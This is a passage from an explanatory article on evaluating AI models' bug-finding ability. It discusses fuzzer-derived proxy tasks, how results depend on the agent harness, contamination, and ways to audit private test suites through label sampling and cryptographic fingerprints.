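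These scores do not measure recall, because the tasks contain no defects to find. Shi and colleagues call the test a proxy, and another part of their study gives it some support. Five models explored 11 programs for 12 hours each and found 13 different confirmed bugs. Individually, the models found 7, 5, 4, 2 and 0 bugs, with some bugs found by more than one model. Their scores on the fixed tasks with the tool put them in the same order, except that two models tied. Five models are too few to establish the link, and the longer test used a preview version of the leading model.

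The tasks also leave out code that fuzzers can't reach, because a fuzzer reached every target. Each configuration had one attempt per task, and results depended heavily on the software around the model. Kimi-K2.6 solved 35.0% of tasks in Claude Code and 3.7% in another agent program, Terminus 2. Shi and colleagues say that tests limited to recent cases only delay contamination, but they have published their own tasks, so future models could train on worked solutions. New branches are easy to collect, though, because a fuzzer finds them automatically.

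### Checking a secret suite

According to The Decoder, OpenAI is building its own non-public tests. Keeping tests private protects the answers but prevents outsiders from checking for wrong labels, defects that are too easy, or clues in the code. Mahmud found the six faulty pairs in his suite by examining the cases behind the apparent misses. Only the owner of a private suite can make such corrections, and a company that tests its own product has little reason to look for errors that raise its score.

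A secret suite may also leak. Testing a commercial model normally requires sending the cases to the developer's computers, and outsiders then have to trust the developer not to keep the cases for training.

A suite's owner can allow some checks without publishing the whole suite. An independent inspector could check the labels in a random sample of cases. If a sample of 59 contains no errors, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the suite's labels are wrong. The owner could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the suite before the test and release the cases after retiring them. Anyone could then confirm that the owner had not changed the suite after seeing the results, but the fingerprint would not show whether the developer had seen the cases beforehand.
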